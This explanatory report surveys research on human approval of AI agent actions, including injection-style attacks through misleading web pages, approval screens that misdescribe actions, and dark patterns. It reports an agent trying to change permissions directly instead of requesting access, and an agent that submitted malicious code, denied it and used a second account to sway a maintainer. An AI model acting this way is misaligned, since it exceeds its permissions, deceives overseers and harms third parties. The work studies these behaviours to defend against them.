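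Mitchell and colleagues present an argument and a list of designs, not an experiment. The closest test is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 participants used AI for writing tasks. Before they could accept a draft, some had to answer questions about the assumptions behind the AI's plan, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Doing both did not add to the benefit and may have reduced it. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, even though those questions reduced overreliance less.

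Accepting a flawed draft is different from approving a payment or a file transfer. Such questions also do not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three methods of forcing people to think first all failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendation. Reviewers could also learn to type the same few words as their reason each time, without considering the request.

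The method takes time and can frustrate users. Ghosh and colleagues note that in earlier research, the designs that most reduced overreliance often frustrated people. Mitchell and colleagues accept that users may dislike such systems, and do not expect better screens to be enough without breaks, training and practice at the underlying task. The Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, which reported on their proposal, calls it very inconvenient and adds that it should not apply to every trivial matter.

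If each reason takes 30 seconds to write, a reviewer with 50 requests a day would spend an extra 25 minutes writing reasons, nearly as long as the decisions would take with the fourth screen. Asking for reasons on only the five most consequential requests would take two and a half minutes. But someone would have to pick those five correctly, and the transfer of report.csv looked ordinary.

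## A browser approval screen built from the action that will run

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, all four screens described the pending action correctly. But in 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed that approval screens in some real coding assistants could misdescribe what the assistant would do, and vendors disagreed on whether this was a flaw. After the 2026 finding, Amazon, Google and Cursor released fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*. Anthropic disputed that its product was at fault, arguing that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision.

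Anthropic's argument is reasonable if the screen describes the edit accurately. Otherwise, the user has decided on a different action from the one that will run. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) takes the vendors' response to the 2025 finding as a sign that the field hasn't agreed on what an approval should guarantee, and proposes a definition.

### From signed documents to agents

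The definition builds on older work on digital signatures. To sign a file, a computer combines its contents with a secret key and produces a code that others can check. The signer reads the document on a screen, but the computer signs the stored data. If the two differ, the signature is mathematically valid but belongs to a document the signer never saw, much as Bybit's signers approved a transfer that their screens misrepresented. In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named the property that prevents this "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Josang and Alfayyadh, in *Robust WYSIWYS* (2008), point out that a compromised computer can wrongly make people liable for what they signed or free them from liability.

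Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (2005), object that "what you see is what you sign" can't be literally true, because people see only one possible representation of the bits they sign. In practice, it matters which program produces that representation and whether an attacker can influence it. A hardware wallet, a small device that holds the keys to a cryptocurrency account, has its own display, so malicious software on the owner's computer can't change what the owner reads there.

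Weng calls the equivalent property for agents consent integrity. It has four conditions:

1. A trusted component outside the agent builds the display from the action itself and does not rely on the agent's description.
2. The display includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go and what the action will permanently delete.
3. The agent can't draw on the display, cover it or answer it.
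4. The approval permits only the action that the display described.

A complete display is hard to achieve for coding agents, because a command can start a program whose effects no software can fully predict. Weng therefore settles for a weaker guarantee. If the trusted component can't explain an action, it has to label the action uninspectable instead of presenting it as safe.

That caution leads to many prompts. Weng ran a prototype on two public collections of commands. It let through 10.0% of 1,330 known misuses of ordinary tools without a warning. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it asked for approval 95.9% of the time and labelled 87.0% of the commands uninspectable, mostly because the tool was not on its trusted list. A longer list would reduce the number of prompts but let more misuse through. Users asked to approve nearly every command would probably stop reading the screen, even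 if it was accurate.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Web forms are usually easier to explain than program commands. A payment form, for example, already contains a recipient and an amount. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a browser whose agent reads pages, types and clicks for the user.

In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to save a transfer as a draft. The page's only button is labeled "Save draft", but pressing it sends 5,000 to a stranger. The table compares the card with a conventional approval screen, which takes its description from the label.

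| | Conventional screen | Verifiable Action Card |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Save draft | Transfer |
| Recipient | Not shown | The stranger's address |
| Amount | Not shown | 5,000 |
| Source of the details | Not shown | The web page |
| Risk level | Not shown | Elevated |

The conventional screen matches the request exactly, so even a careful user would approve it. The card shows a transfer when the user asked for a draft, so the same user needs no special knowledge to refuse.

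The card has five parts:

1. The browser marks everything that comes from the page, including button labels, as untrusted. The agent may still follow instructions in marked text, so Irshad and colleagues do not rely on the marking alone.
2. Before a write action, the browser's own code inspects the form that the agent is about to submit. It reads the type of action, the site that will receive the data, the recipient, the amount and any attached file.
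3. The browser shows these facts in its own interface, where a web page can't add, hide or restyle anything. Refusal is the default and has the most prominent button.
4. Fixed rules compare the facts with the user's typed request. They raise the risk level if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is trying to submit something. If the user supplied every detail, a single tap is enough to approve.
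5. When the request is about to leave the browser, the code reads the recipient and the amount again. If either has changed since the approval, it cancels the action and shows the card again.

The rules in part 4 automate the comparison Nadia could make when she asked for a summary and saw a payment. They use the user's own words as an independent check and need no additional AI model that a web page could influence. But they cover only write actions, so they can't stop an agent from giving a false summary of a misleading page.

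The final check resembles dynamic linking, the EU rule that ties a payment code to an amount and a payee. Irshad and colleagues tested the check in one scenario, in which the recipient changed after approval, and left systematic testing to future work.

Comparing the details again is not always enough, because an unchanged request can have a different effect later. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026) calls this stale consent. Suppose someone approves "delete all inactive accounts" when the list contains 12 accounts, but it contains 300 by the time the command runs. Checking the command's wording would not reveal the difference. The paper proposes EffectGuard, which first does a trial run of a risky action and ties the approval to the effect.

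### The test with 24 scenarios

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 13 harmful and 11 legitimate scenarios. A local server recorded what each web page received, so a harmful action counted only if it really happened, whatever the agent reported. They compared four conditions:

| Approval step | Harmful actions completed | Legitimate tasks completed | Approvals per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
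| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Conventional screen | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card without marked page content | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

Agents completed only 80% of legitimate tasks even with no approval step, and the card never wrongly blocked one, so the card did not cause most of the failures on these tasks. Marking the page content did not change how many harmful actions agents completed, so the protection came from the other parts.

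Some models resisted openly suspicious instructions, such as a demand to delete the user's account. Disguised actions succeeded more often, because the agent seemed to be doing what the user had asked. The transfer labelled "Save draft" went through in every trial with the conventional screen.

Irshad and colleagues say that the card reduced harmful actions to 0% on all five open-weight models, but they give two baselines, 68–100% and 80–100%. Without an approval step, harmful actions succeeded 68% of the time with Gemini-2.5-Flash, 80% with Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-32B, 83% with gpt-oss-120B and 100% with Qwen3.6-27B. The 68–100% range therefore covers all five models, while the 80–100% range leaves out Gemini. Gemini is proprietary, so only four of the five models are open-weight. A separate small run with GPT-4.1, also proprietary, gave 80% without the card and 0% with it.

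The 100% figure comes from very few trials, since Qwen3.6-27B contributed only seven across all conditions. Only Gemini and gpt-oss-120B ran the full set of scenarios, and they account for 248 of the 293 trials. With 24 scenarios, four conditions and three repetitions, each should have produced 288 trials, but Irshad and colleagues count only 133 and 115. They excluded trials in which the agent took no action or reached no clear outcome, for instance because the model's provider was limiting requests. Uneven exclusions could have shifted the percentages, but probably not enough to explain a fall from 78% to zero.

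If the remaining trials were evenly spread, about 40 of them tested a harmful scenario with the card. More repetitions would add little, because the card's rules always produce the same verdict for the same request and form. New kinds of harmful pages would be a better test.

### A rule in place of a reviewer

The evaluation used a simple rule instead of human reviewers. For the conventional screen, the rule refused the action if the description contained one of five words, such as "transfer" or "delete", that the user's request did not. For the card, it refused whenever the risk level was elevated and approved everything else.

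The 0% therefore means that whenever an agent attempted a harmful action, the software either cancelled it or raised its risk level, but not how often people would heed the warning. A browser that refused every elevated-risk action without asking the user would have had the same result.

The simulated person looked for alarming words on the conventional screen but was given a ready-made risk rating on the card. That rating may explain part of the difference in results, which Irshad and colleagues attribute entirely to truthful information because the simulated person was the same. Testing the card without the rating would show how much the truthful details contribute by themselves.

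They acknowledge that any approval step would be weaker if users were distracted or approved out of habit, and they plan a study with people. Until then, the formula from the first section can be used to estimate roughly how much harm inattention could cause. With the card, agents attempted the harmful action in 76% of the harmful trials. If reviewers approved 24.2% of those actions, as they did with the best screen in the four-screen study, about 18% of the harmful trials would end in harm. If they approved 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 66% would, which is not far below the 78% without any approval step.

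Both approval rates come from different tasks, and the card's final check would stop some harmful actions without a reviewer. The warning and refusing by default might also make people more careful. But the card required 0.94 approvals per legitimate task, so someone who gave the agent 30 such tasks a day would see about 28 requests, enough to become habituated to them.

### Proof that a person approved

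A truthful screen also gives no protection if the agent can answer it. Vivek Vuppala, a product developer, argues in the Biometric Update opinion piece *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* that a record of approval means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. He accepts a signed-in session for routine requests, but for riskier ones he wants something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap.

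*Secure Payment Confirmation* (2025), a white paper from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, describes a passkey as a digital key that people mostly use to log in without a password. The key is typically stored on a phone, computer or security key, and the device uses it only after the owner confirms, for example with a fingerprint. An agent that can fill in a form and press a button on a web page still can't supply the fingerprint.

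The same key can also sign a payment. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) is a draft web standard for doing this at online checkouts. The browser shows the payee and the amount in its own dialog, the customer confirms with their passkey, and the device signs the details for the bank to check.

The signature covers the payee and the amount, which the FIDO Alliance says helps meet the EU's dynamic linking requirement. Together with the browser's dialog, the signature can give the bank confidence that the user saw and agreed to these details. However, Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation*, a guide to browser features, lists support for the standard in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari.

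A valid signature is strong evidence that someone who could unlock the passkey agreed to this payment, but it does not prove that they read the amount or understood whom they were paying. Weng makes the same distinction about consent integrity, which guarantees "fidelity of presentation, not comprehension".

The signature should also cover only one request. In Vuppala's hypothetical example, an employee named Emily asks an AI assistant to request viewing access to a dashboard. Her confirmation allows one request for that dashboard at that level of access, and it expires if the assistant doesn't use it. The assistant needs a new confirmation to request a different dashboard or more access. If a network error makes the assistant submit the same request again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

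None of this helps if the agent can act without asking. When Vuppala's team tested an assistant of this kind, a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the access request and tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do so. Vuppala's solution is to give the agent an account that cannot change permissions, so the application refuses the attempt. Weng's design also requires every consequential action to pass through the trusted component, but this is only an assumption in the prototype, which does not enforce it.

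### A truthful display of the wrong payee

If Nadia had used a browser with the card and told its agent to pay Halder's invoice, the card would have shown the payment the agent was about to make: 18,400 euros to the account ending in 7731. It would probably also have shown a warning that the account number did not come from her request.

But she would see the same warning for a genuine invoice, because she doesn't normally type her suppliers' account numbers. None of the 11 legitimate scenarios tested this. In each one, the action either stayed on the same site or used a recipient and an amount that the user had supplied, so the rules did not raise the risk level. The 0% rate of wrongly blocked tasks therefore doesn't cover ordinary invoices. The simulated reviewer would refuse to pay any of them, and a real reviewer would probably learn to ignore the warning.

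If Nadia copied the account number and the amount from the invoice into her request, the card would treat both as her own input and require only a single tap. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A passkey would only add proof that she agreed to pay the account ending in 7731, and she would still need her own supplier record to see that the account wasn't Halder's.

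## People supervising web agents on manipulative pages

The Verifiable Action Card would show Nadia the recipient and amount of a payment, but a web form can commit her to other things too. If her agent subscribes to a supplier's newsletter, the form may include a pre-ticked box that lets the supplier share her details with advertisers. Or a shop may slip an extra product into her basket at the checkout. Both are dark patterns, interface designs that push users towards choices they would not otherwise make.

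Like the altered invoice, a dark pattern can manipulate the agent's proposal without giving the agent any instructions. Dark patterns were designed to trick people, so they can also work on a reviewer who looks at the same page. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a benchmark of manipulative web tasks, had 200 people do the tasks themselves. On real websites, the dark patterns succeeded 33.4% of the time.

### How agents fared alone

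For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites that imitated shops, social networks and video services. Each contained one dark pattern and came with an ordinary task, such as buying paper towels or cancelling a membership. Six agents tried all 16 tasks. Four were general language models connected to browser-control software. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were products built to operate a screen.

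The general models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six of the 16 dark patterns. Operator did best, avoiding 11 and stopping to ask the user what to do in the other five tasks.

When the agents avoided a dark pattern, it was rarely because they had recognised it. None explicitly identified more than six, and many successes were side effects of a simple habit, such as picking the first item at a reasonable price. Agents that did recognise a dark pattern didn't always avoid it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked, but left it ticked because the task did not require them to change it.

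### Eight tasks alone and eight with Operator

In the second part of the study, 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator. They did not know that the study was about dark patterns. For the oversight tasks, they watched a recording of Operator at work and could pause it. Letting the recording play on counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

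The table shows how often participants avoided the dark pattern in nine of the tasks. In the other seven, those overseeing Operator avoided it every time, and those working alone did so at least 83% of the time.

| Dark pattern | Alone | Overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item in the basket | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Advert that looks like a search result | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Ticked box for sharing data | 33.3% | 80.0% |
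| Confusingly worded consent box | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Data sharing as a condition of subscribing | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Data-sharing clause deep in the terms | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration form that blocks a comment | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Claim that many people bought the product | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Countdown timer | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Average avoidance across all 16 tasks rose from 72% to 85%. Tang and colleagues write that it improved in 14 tasks, but their figures show ten increases, four ties at 100% and two falls. Only 10 to 12 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a rate by eight to ten percentage points, and both falls are too small to be good evidence that avoidance got worse.

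Some of the improvement probably came from Operator rather than the people watching it. Operator had avoided the extra basket item on its own, so a participant who let a similar recording play to the end would have avoided it too.

The reviewers' contribution is easier to judge from the five tasks in which Operator had stopped to ask: the ticked box, the confusing consent box, the two other data-sharing tasks and the registration form. These tasks had the lowest avoidance rates with oversight, averaging 54%, compared with 33% for people working alone. Oversight seems to have helped, but the reviewers still let through nearly half of the cases that a cautious agent would have referred to them.

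Some of these cases weren't mistakes. Some participants didn't mind sharing their data, and one was willing to trade privacy for a free service. Under the scoring rules, participants could avoid three of the dark patterns only by abandoning the task, so someone who knowingly accepted the terms still counted as having fallen for the dark pattern.

People and agents also tend to miss the same things. *SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found both most susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information. A human reviewer therefore adds less protection than a reviewer with different weaknesses would. Familiarity may partly explain the shared weaknesses. The researchers inserted dark patterns into shopping websites, and 25 of their 29 participants believed the patterns were the sites' own because they looked like what such sites normally show.

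### Narrowed attention and mental load

Participants who oversaw Operator often looked only where it was working. Four said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and two said they had inspected only the tab it opened. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then returned to the page, noticed that the bags might be too small, and said they would not have chosen them.

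The questionnaire results are in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone. With 176 tasks in each condition, chance could produce a difference of about ten percentage points.

Judging from the interviews, supervising the agent also added to participants' mental load. The screen showed the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed an action as the page changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something, such as whether it had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Guessing at the agent's reasons left them less attention for examining the page.

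Participants often protected themselves by skipping a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This works even if they don't understand the trick. It would also stop legitimate tasks, but the study couldn't measure how many because every website contained a dark pattern.

### What a recording cannot test

A person watching a recording of an agent has to accept the whole sequence or abandon the task. With a live agent, they could take over for one step, such as unticking a box, and then let the agent carry on, which might make them more willing to intervene. They might also step away during a long task, whereas the participants watched a short video with a researcher on the call.

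Counting continued playback as approval also means that people who weren't paying attention are counted as approving. A confirmation screen that waits for a click at least separates people who answered from people who were looking elsewhere. The participants also had nothing to lose, since the names, addresses and purchases were fictional.

OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 and merged it into ChatGPT that July, so the results for agents alone are weak evidence about current systems, which may recognise more dark patterns. The human results should stay relevant for longer, but a better agent could change them too. If an agent almost never falls for a trick, the people overseeing it will have even less reason to look at the rest of the page.

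### When the assistant itself misleads

Tang's participants could still see the misleading page themselves. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied people who learned about their task mainly through an assistant that someone else had compromised. In the first situation, the page misleads both the agent and the person. In the second, the assistant that the person trusts to explain the task is misleading, so asking it for more detail may only produce more persuasive falsehoods.

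Li and colleagues recruited 303 people online and gave each of them three of nine tasks, including choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report, answering emails and comparing travel options. In every task, the researchers made the assistant's work biased, false or harmful to the user. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

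The researchers also compared three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Share who noticed something |
|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task at a suspicious answer | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% of the people who saw the disclaimer could say what was wrong. The alert appeared at the right moment and required a response, yet three-quarters of those who received it reported nothing unusual. Its five-point advantage over the reminder could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues also give inconsistent group sizes, with roughly 100 people per warning in the method but 183, 60 and 60 in the results. No group worked with an honest assistant, so it is unclear how many people would have answered "unsure" anyway.

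The alert helped most when the answer was easy to check. In a web-search task, the share of participants who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the alert. When participants compared travel options, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. People can open a search citation in a moment, but to catch a false price in a comparison they have to look up the fares again.

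Bad experiences with AI seemed to help a little. People who had had one, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed something in 9.5% of cases, compared with 5.0% for people who had not. People who said they relied on their own judgement to question the assistant also did better. Technical experts did no better than others, and people's confidence in their ability to spot problems made no difference.

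Participants who missed the deception often trusted the assistant more after seeing reminders or alerts, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected system. One said that the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". This goes beyond ordinary automation bias, since the warnings were meant to cause doubt.

Li and colleagues propose training people with simulated deception. More than 90% of the participants who noticed something under the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. But these participants had already caught the problem, and the researchers did not test whether they behaved differently later.

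### When an explanation counts as evidence

An explanation is evidence that a proposal is safe only if a manipulated agent is less likely to give it than an unmanipulated one. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are manipulated, and the agent gives a convincing reason for 9 of those 10 and for 970 of the 990 harmless ones. Of the 979 proposals with a convincing reason, 9 are manipulated, so a convincing reason lowers the chance that a proposal is manipulated only from 1.0% to 0.9%.

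Now suppose the reviewer compares each proposal with an independent record, which matches the same 970 harmless proposals but only one of the manipulated ones. The risk that a matching proposal is manipulated falls to one in 971, or about 0.1%. Both risk figures are hypothetical, but the difference between them does not depend on how well the agent writes. A well-written explanation is no more reassuring than a clumsy one if the agent would have explained a manipulated action equally well.

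Explanations can still direct a reviewer to evidence. If an agent says it chose the cheapest bags, the user can check the other prices directly rather than rely on the agent's claim, though this works only if the page shows the real prices. An agent's admission of a problem also deserves more weight than its reassurance. Someone who wanted a payment approved, for example, would gain little from having the agent report that it could not confirm the account number.

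Even when nobody has interfered with the agent, the user can spot an ordinary misunderstanding from its reasons, such as buying the cheapest pack when the user wanted the largest. The thirteen participants who had to guess Operator's motives would have benefited from knowing them. However, Tang and colleagues caution that an agent's stated reasons may be made up after the fact and not reflect how it decided.

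They recommend that confirmation screens show which parts of a page the agent inspected, which options it considered and which manipulative features it flagged or overlooked. The rise in trust that Li and colleagues observed is a reason to be careful about who writes that list, because a compromised agent could claim checks it never made. A separate recorder, like the one in the four-screen study, could show that the agent never opened the terms and conditions, even if the agent claimed to have read them.

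### The maintainer who refused

People sometimes resist an agent that argues for approval. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran agents on a simulated hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the agents had open internet access and that AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

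In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and pressed the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The agent was pursuing its assigned task and no outsider had steered it, so this was not a manipulated proposal. Although the maintainer was not the agent's user, they faced the same decision as any reviewer, and the agent gave them reasons to approve.

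SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the maintainer also had help from a student, Sinan Can Demir, who publicly warned that the code was malicious. The agent denied this, then used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the change and approved of it. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student* reports that both accounts argued in detail that Demir was wrong.

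Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with help from another AI model, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons. The two accounts had seemed to offer separate opinions, but both came from the agent whose code was in question. Running the code gave Demir evidence that didn't depend on what either account said.

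These reports show that the maintainer could examine the code and had a warning from someone the agent did not control. They do not describe how the maintainer decided, so any other advantage is an inference. The code came from a stranger, whom a maintainer has less reason to trust than an assistant they chose. Refusing probably did little harm, because the project could carry on without the change, and nothing in the reports suggests a deadline.

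A hurried user often has none of this. The request comes from their own assistant, refusing it delays their own work, and nobody else reviews it. AISI does not treat the outcome as proof that human review is reliable. It says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Users also can't always try an action safely first, the way Demir did with the code. Nadia can't run a bank transfer in isolation to see who receives the money. The closest she can get is to phone Halder.

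## A personal assistant governed by rules its user sets in advance

Nadia can phone a supplier about a few requests a month, but not about dozens a day. Well-chosen standing permissions could leave her with only the requests that need a call. But many users first set such rules to get rid of prompts, and they often choose very broad ones.

### How users get rid of prompts

Anthropic's data from June 2026 show how common this is in Claude Code. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had written their own allow rules, including about 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed any program in a language such as Python. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had switched off the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.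 The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still saw.

Some of these choices end badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that could lead to this. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without an approval prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some reports fall in both groups). One user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The reports show how such damage happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

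Zhong and colleagues also blame fixed rules, because a loose rule allows damage and a strict one blocks legitimate work until the user loses patience and switches it off.

### A simulated day with 18 actions

An experiment from August 2026, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), tested whether people are better protected if they write rules before the agent starts. Yan analysed the decisions of 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions over a day of emails and travel plans. The user's requests required 11 of these actions, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond the requests.

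Yan compared three arrangements:

1. Participants approved or refused every action.
2. A language model had decided beforehand which actions needed a prompt. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones.
3. Participants first wrote one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never". Five of the requested actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

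| | Approve each action | Automated review | Rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions let through | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Requested actions blocked | 5.9% | 3.1% | at least 2.9% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The 2.9% covers only the 11 requested actions that "never" rules blocked, and participants may have refused others when prompted. Yan found that most requested actions went ahead in all three groups.

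The group with rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, its rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan concludes that user-written rules do not by themselves provide stronger protection.

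The rules did not save much time either. Writing them took about half a minute per person, which used up most of the time participants saved from fewer prompts. On a second day like the first, the same rules would save about 45 seconds compared with approving everything.

The rules decided very little in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". The group faced 245 unrequested actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through, while "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 (67%). The other two groups approved 40% and 46% of the same actions. If participants had approved actions at the first group's rate when asked, about 39% of all unrequested actions would have gone through, almost the same as without rules. The weaker protection therefore came mostly from participants approving more actions when asked.

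It is unclear why they approved more. Someone who chose "never" for private information received no prompts about it, so the prompts went to participants who may have been more permissive to start with. This can't explain the whole gap, because participants would have approved 54% of all unrequested actions even if they had refused the 46 they were not asked about. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

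The difference from approving everything doesn't seem to come from how Yan filled the groups either. More than half of the people in the rules group joined after random assignment had ended, but the difference was larger, at 25 points, when only the randomly assigned participants were counted.

Both actions involving private information were unrequested, so a rule of "never" would not have blocked anything participants wanted done. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Keeping the decision open was reasonable, since they couldn't know in advance what would come up. But they did not always stick to their earlier views. Before the task, Yan had asked participants what an assistant should do in similar situations. When they had answered "never" but later chose "ask" as their rule, they approved 24 of the 56 matching actions.

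Unrequested actions aren't always harmful. Most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that action widens the gap between the groups: participants approved 32% of the prompts about unrequested actions in the first group, 40% in the second and 61% in the third. The participants had no money or data at risk, and no outsider had manipulated the assistant.

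### Narrower permissions, offered with the request

Yan's participants had to choose rules for whole categories before seeing any actions. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested ConLeash, a system that lets users choose how broad a permission to grant when a request comes up. If the agent requests a search of a sales folder, the user can allow that one search, all searches in the folder, or searches in a wider area. ConLeash then lets requests that fit the permission run and prompts the user again when one goes beyond it, for example a search of the whole home directory. An ordinary "always allow" for the search tool would permit searches of both the folder and the home directory.

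Sixteen people used ConLeash and a conventional prompt on different tasks. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the conventional prompt. Because of their earlier choices, 41.9% of the agent's calls needed no prompt. People seem more willing to give lasting permission when it is narrow and they are responding to a concrete request, although the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it. All the participants used AI agents, and most of their tasks concerned files, commands and messages.

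Before the test, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Narrow options make that habit less dangerous because a careless click permits less. But when the agent reaches the limit of what the user has allowed, the user sees another prompt and may approve it carelessly too.

Participants could also write prohibitions in their own words, such as a ban on sending a tax form to others. ConLeash turned 45 of the 48 prohibitions into working rules. The other three were too vague for it to interpret, such as "don't touch my photos".

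Software practitioners make finer distinctions than Yan's four categories when they grant permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. Their decisions depended on the risk and scope of an action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access and stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. It is much harder to write a rule in advance for whether an action fits the current task than for a folder or a spending limit.

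Many narrow rules can be hard to keep track of. In *AC4A* (2026), software drafts a permission from a plain-language request, such as access to July's calendar, and the user reviews it before it takes effect. Permissions can overlap, so someone who removes one after a scare would need to check whether another still allows the same access.

### When to ask during a long task

Rules determine which actions need approval, but an agent on a long task must also decide how often to check that it is on track. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, model this as a problem of saving time. In a preliminary study, they found that people usually check whether the result looks right and, if it doesn't, search the earlier steps for the first error, correct it, and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. Frequent checks take time, but a late check means a longer search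 and more work to redo.

The model uses each step's chance of success and the time needed to confirm, search and redo. It leaves out the time needed for correction, which the user has to spend no matter when the check comes. It then works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose an agent fills a shopping basket in two halves of 100 seconds each, and a check takes the user ten seconds. There is a 20% chance that the only error occurs in the first half and a 20% chance that it occurs in the second. An error in the first half spoils the second half too. Ignoring the time it takes to find the error, the expected cost of checks and repeated work is:

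- Check only at the end: 10 + 0.2 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 70 seconds
- Check halfway and at the end: 20 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 seconds

The halfway check saves ten seconds on average. If the chance of an error were 5% in each half, the check would instead increase the total from 25 to 30 seconds. It saves time when the chance of an error in the first half is above 10%.

Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent. Participants finished tasks 13.5% faster with the model's checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the checkpoints. The checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so a more reliable agent would need fewer checks, and the checkpoints would save less time.

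The model counts only time, so it is a poor guide to payments, where redoing a task does not recover money sent to the wrong account. Zhou and colleagues suggest including losses other than time and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a broader calculation that accounts for interruptions, questions, mistaken actions and lost privacy.

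When a mistake could do serious harm, there is more reason to ask the user first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats letting a dangerous action run as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary prompt. With that weighting, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. For a reviewer who never tired, the best policy was to ask about almost all of the paper's 125 difficult test actions.

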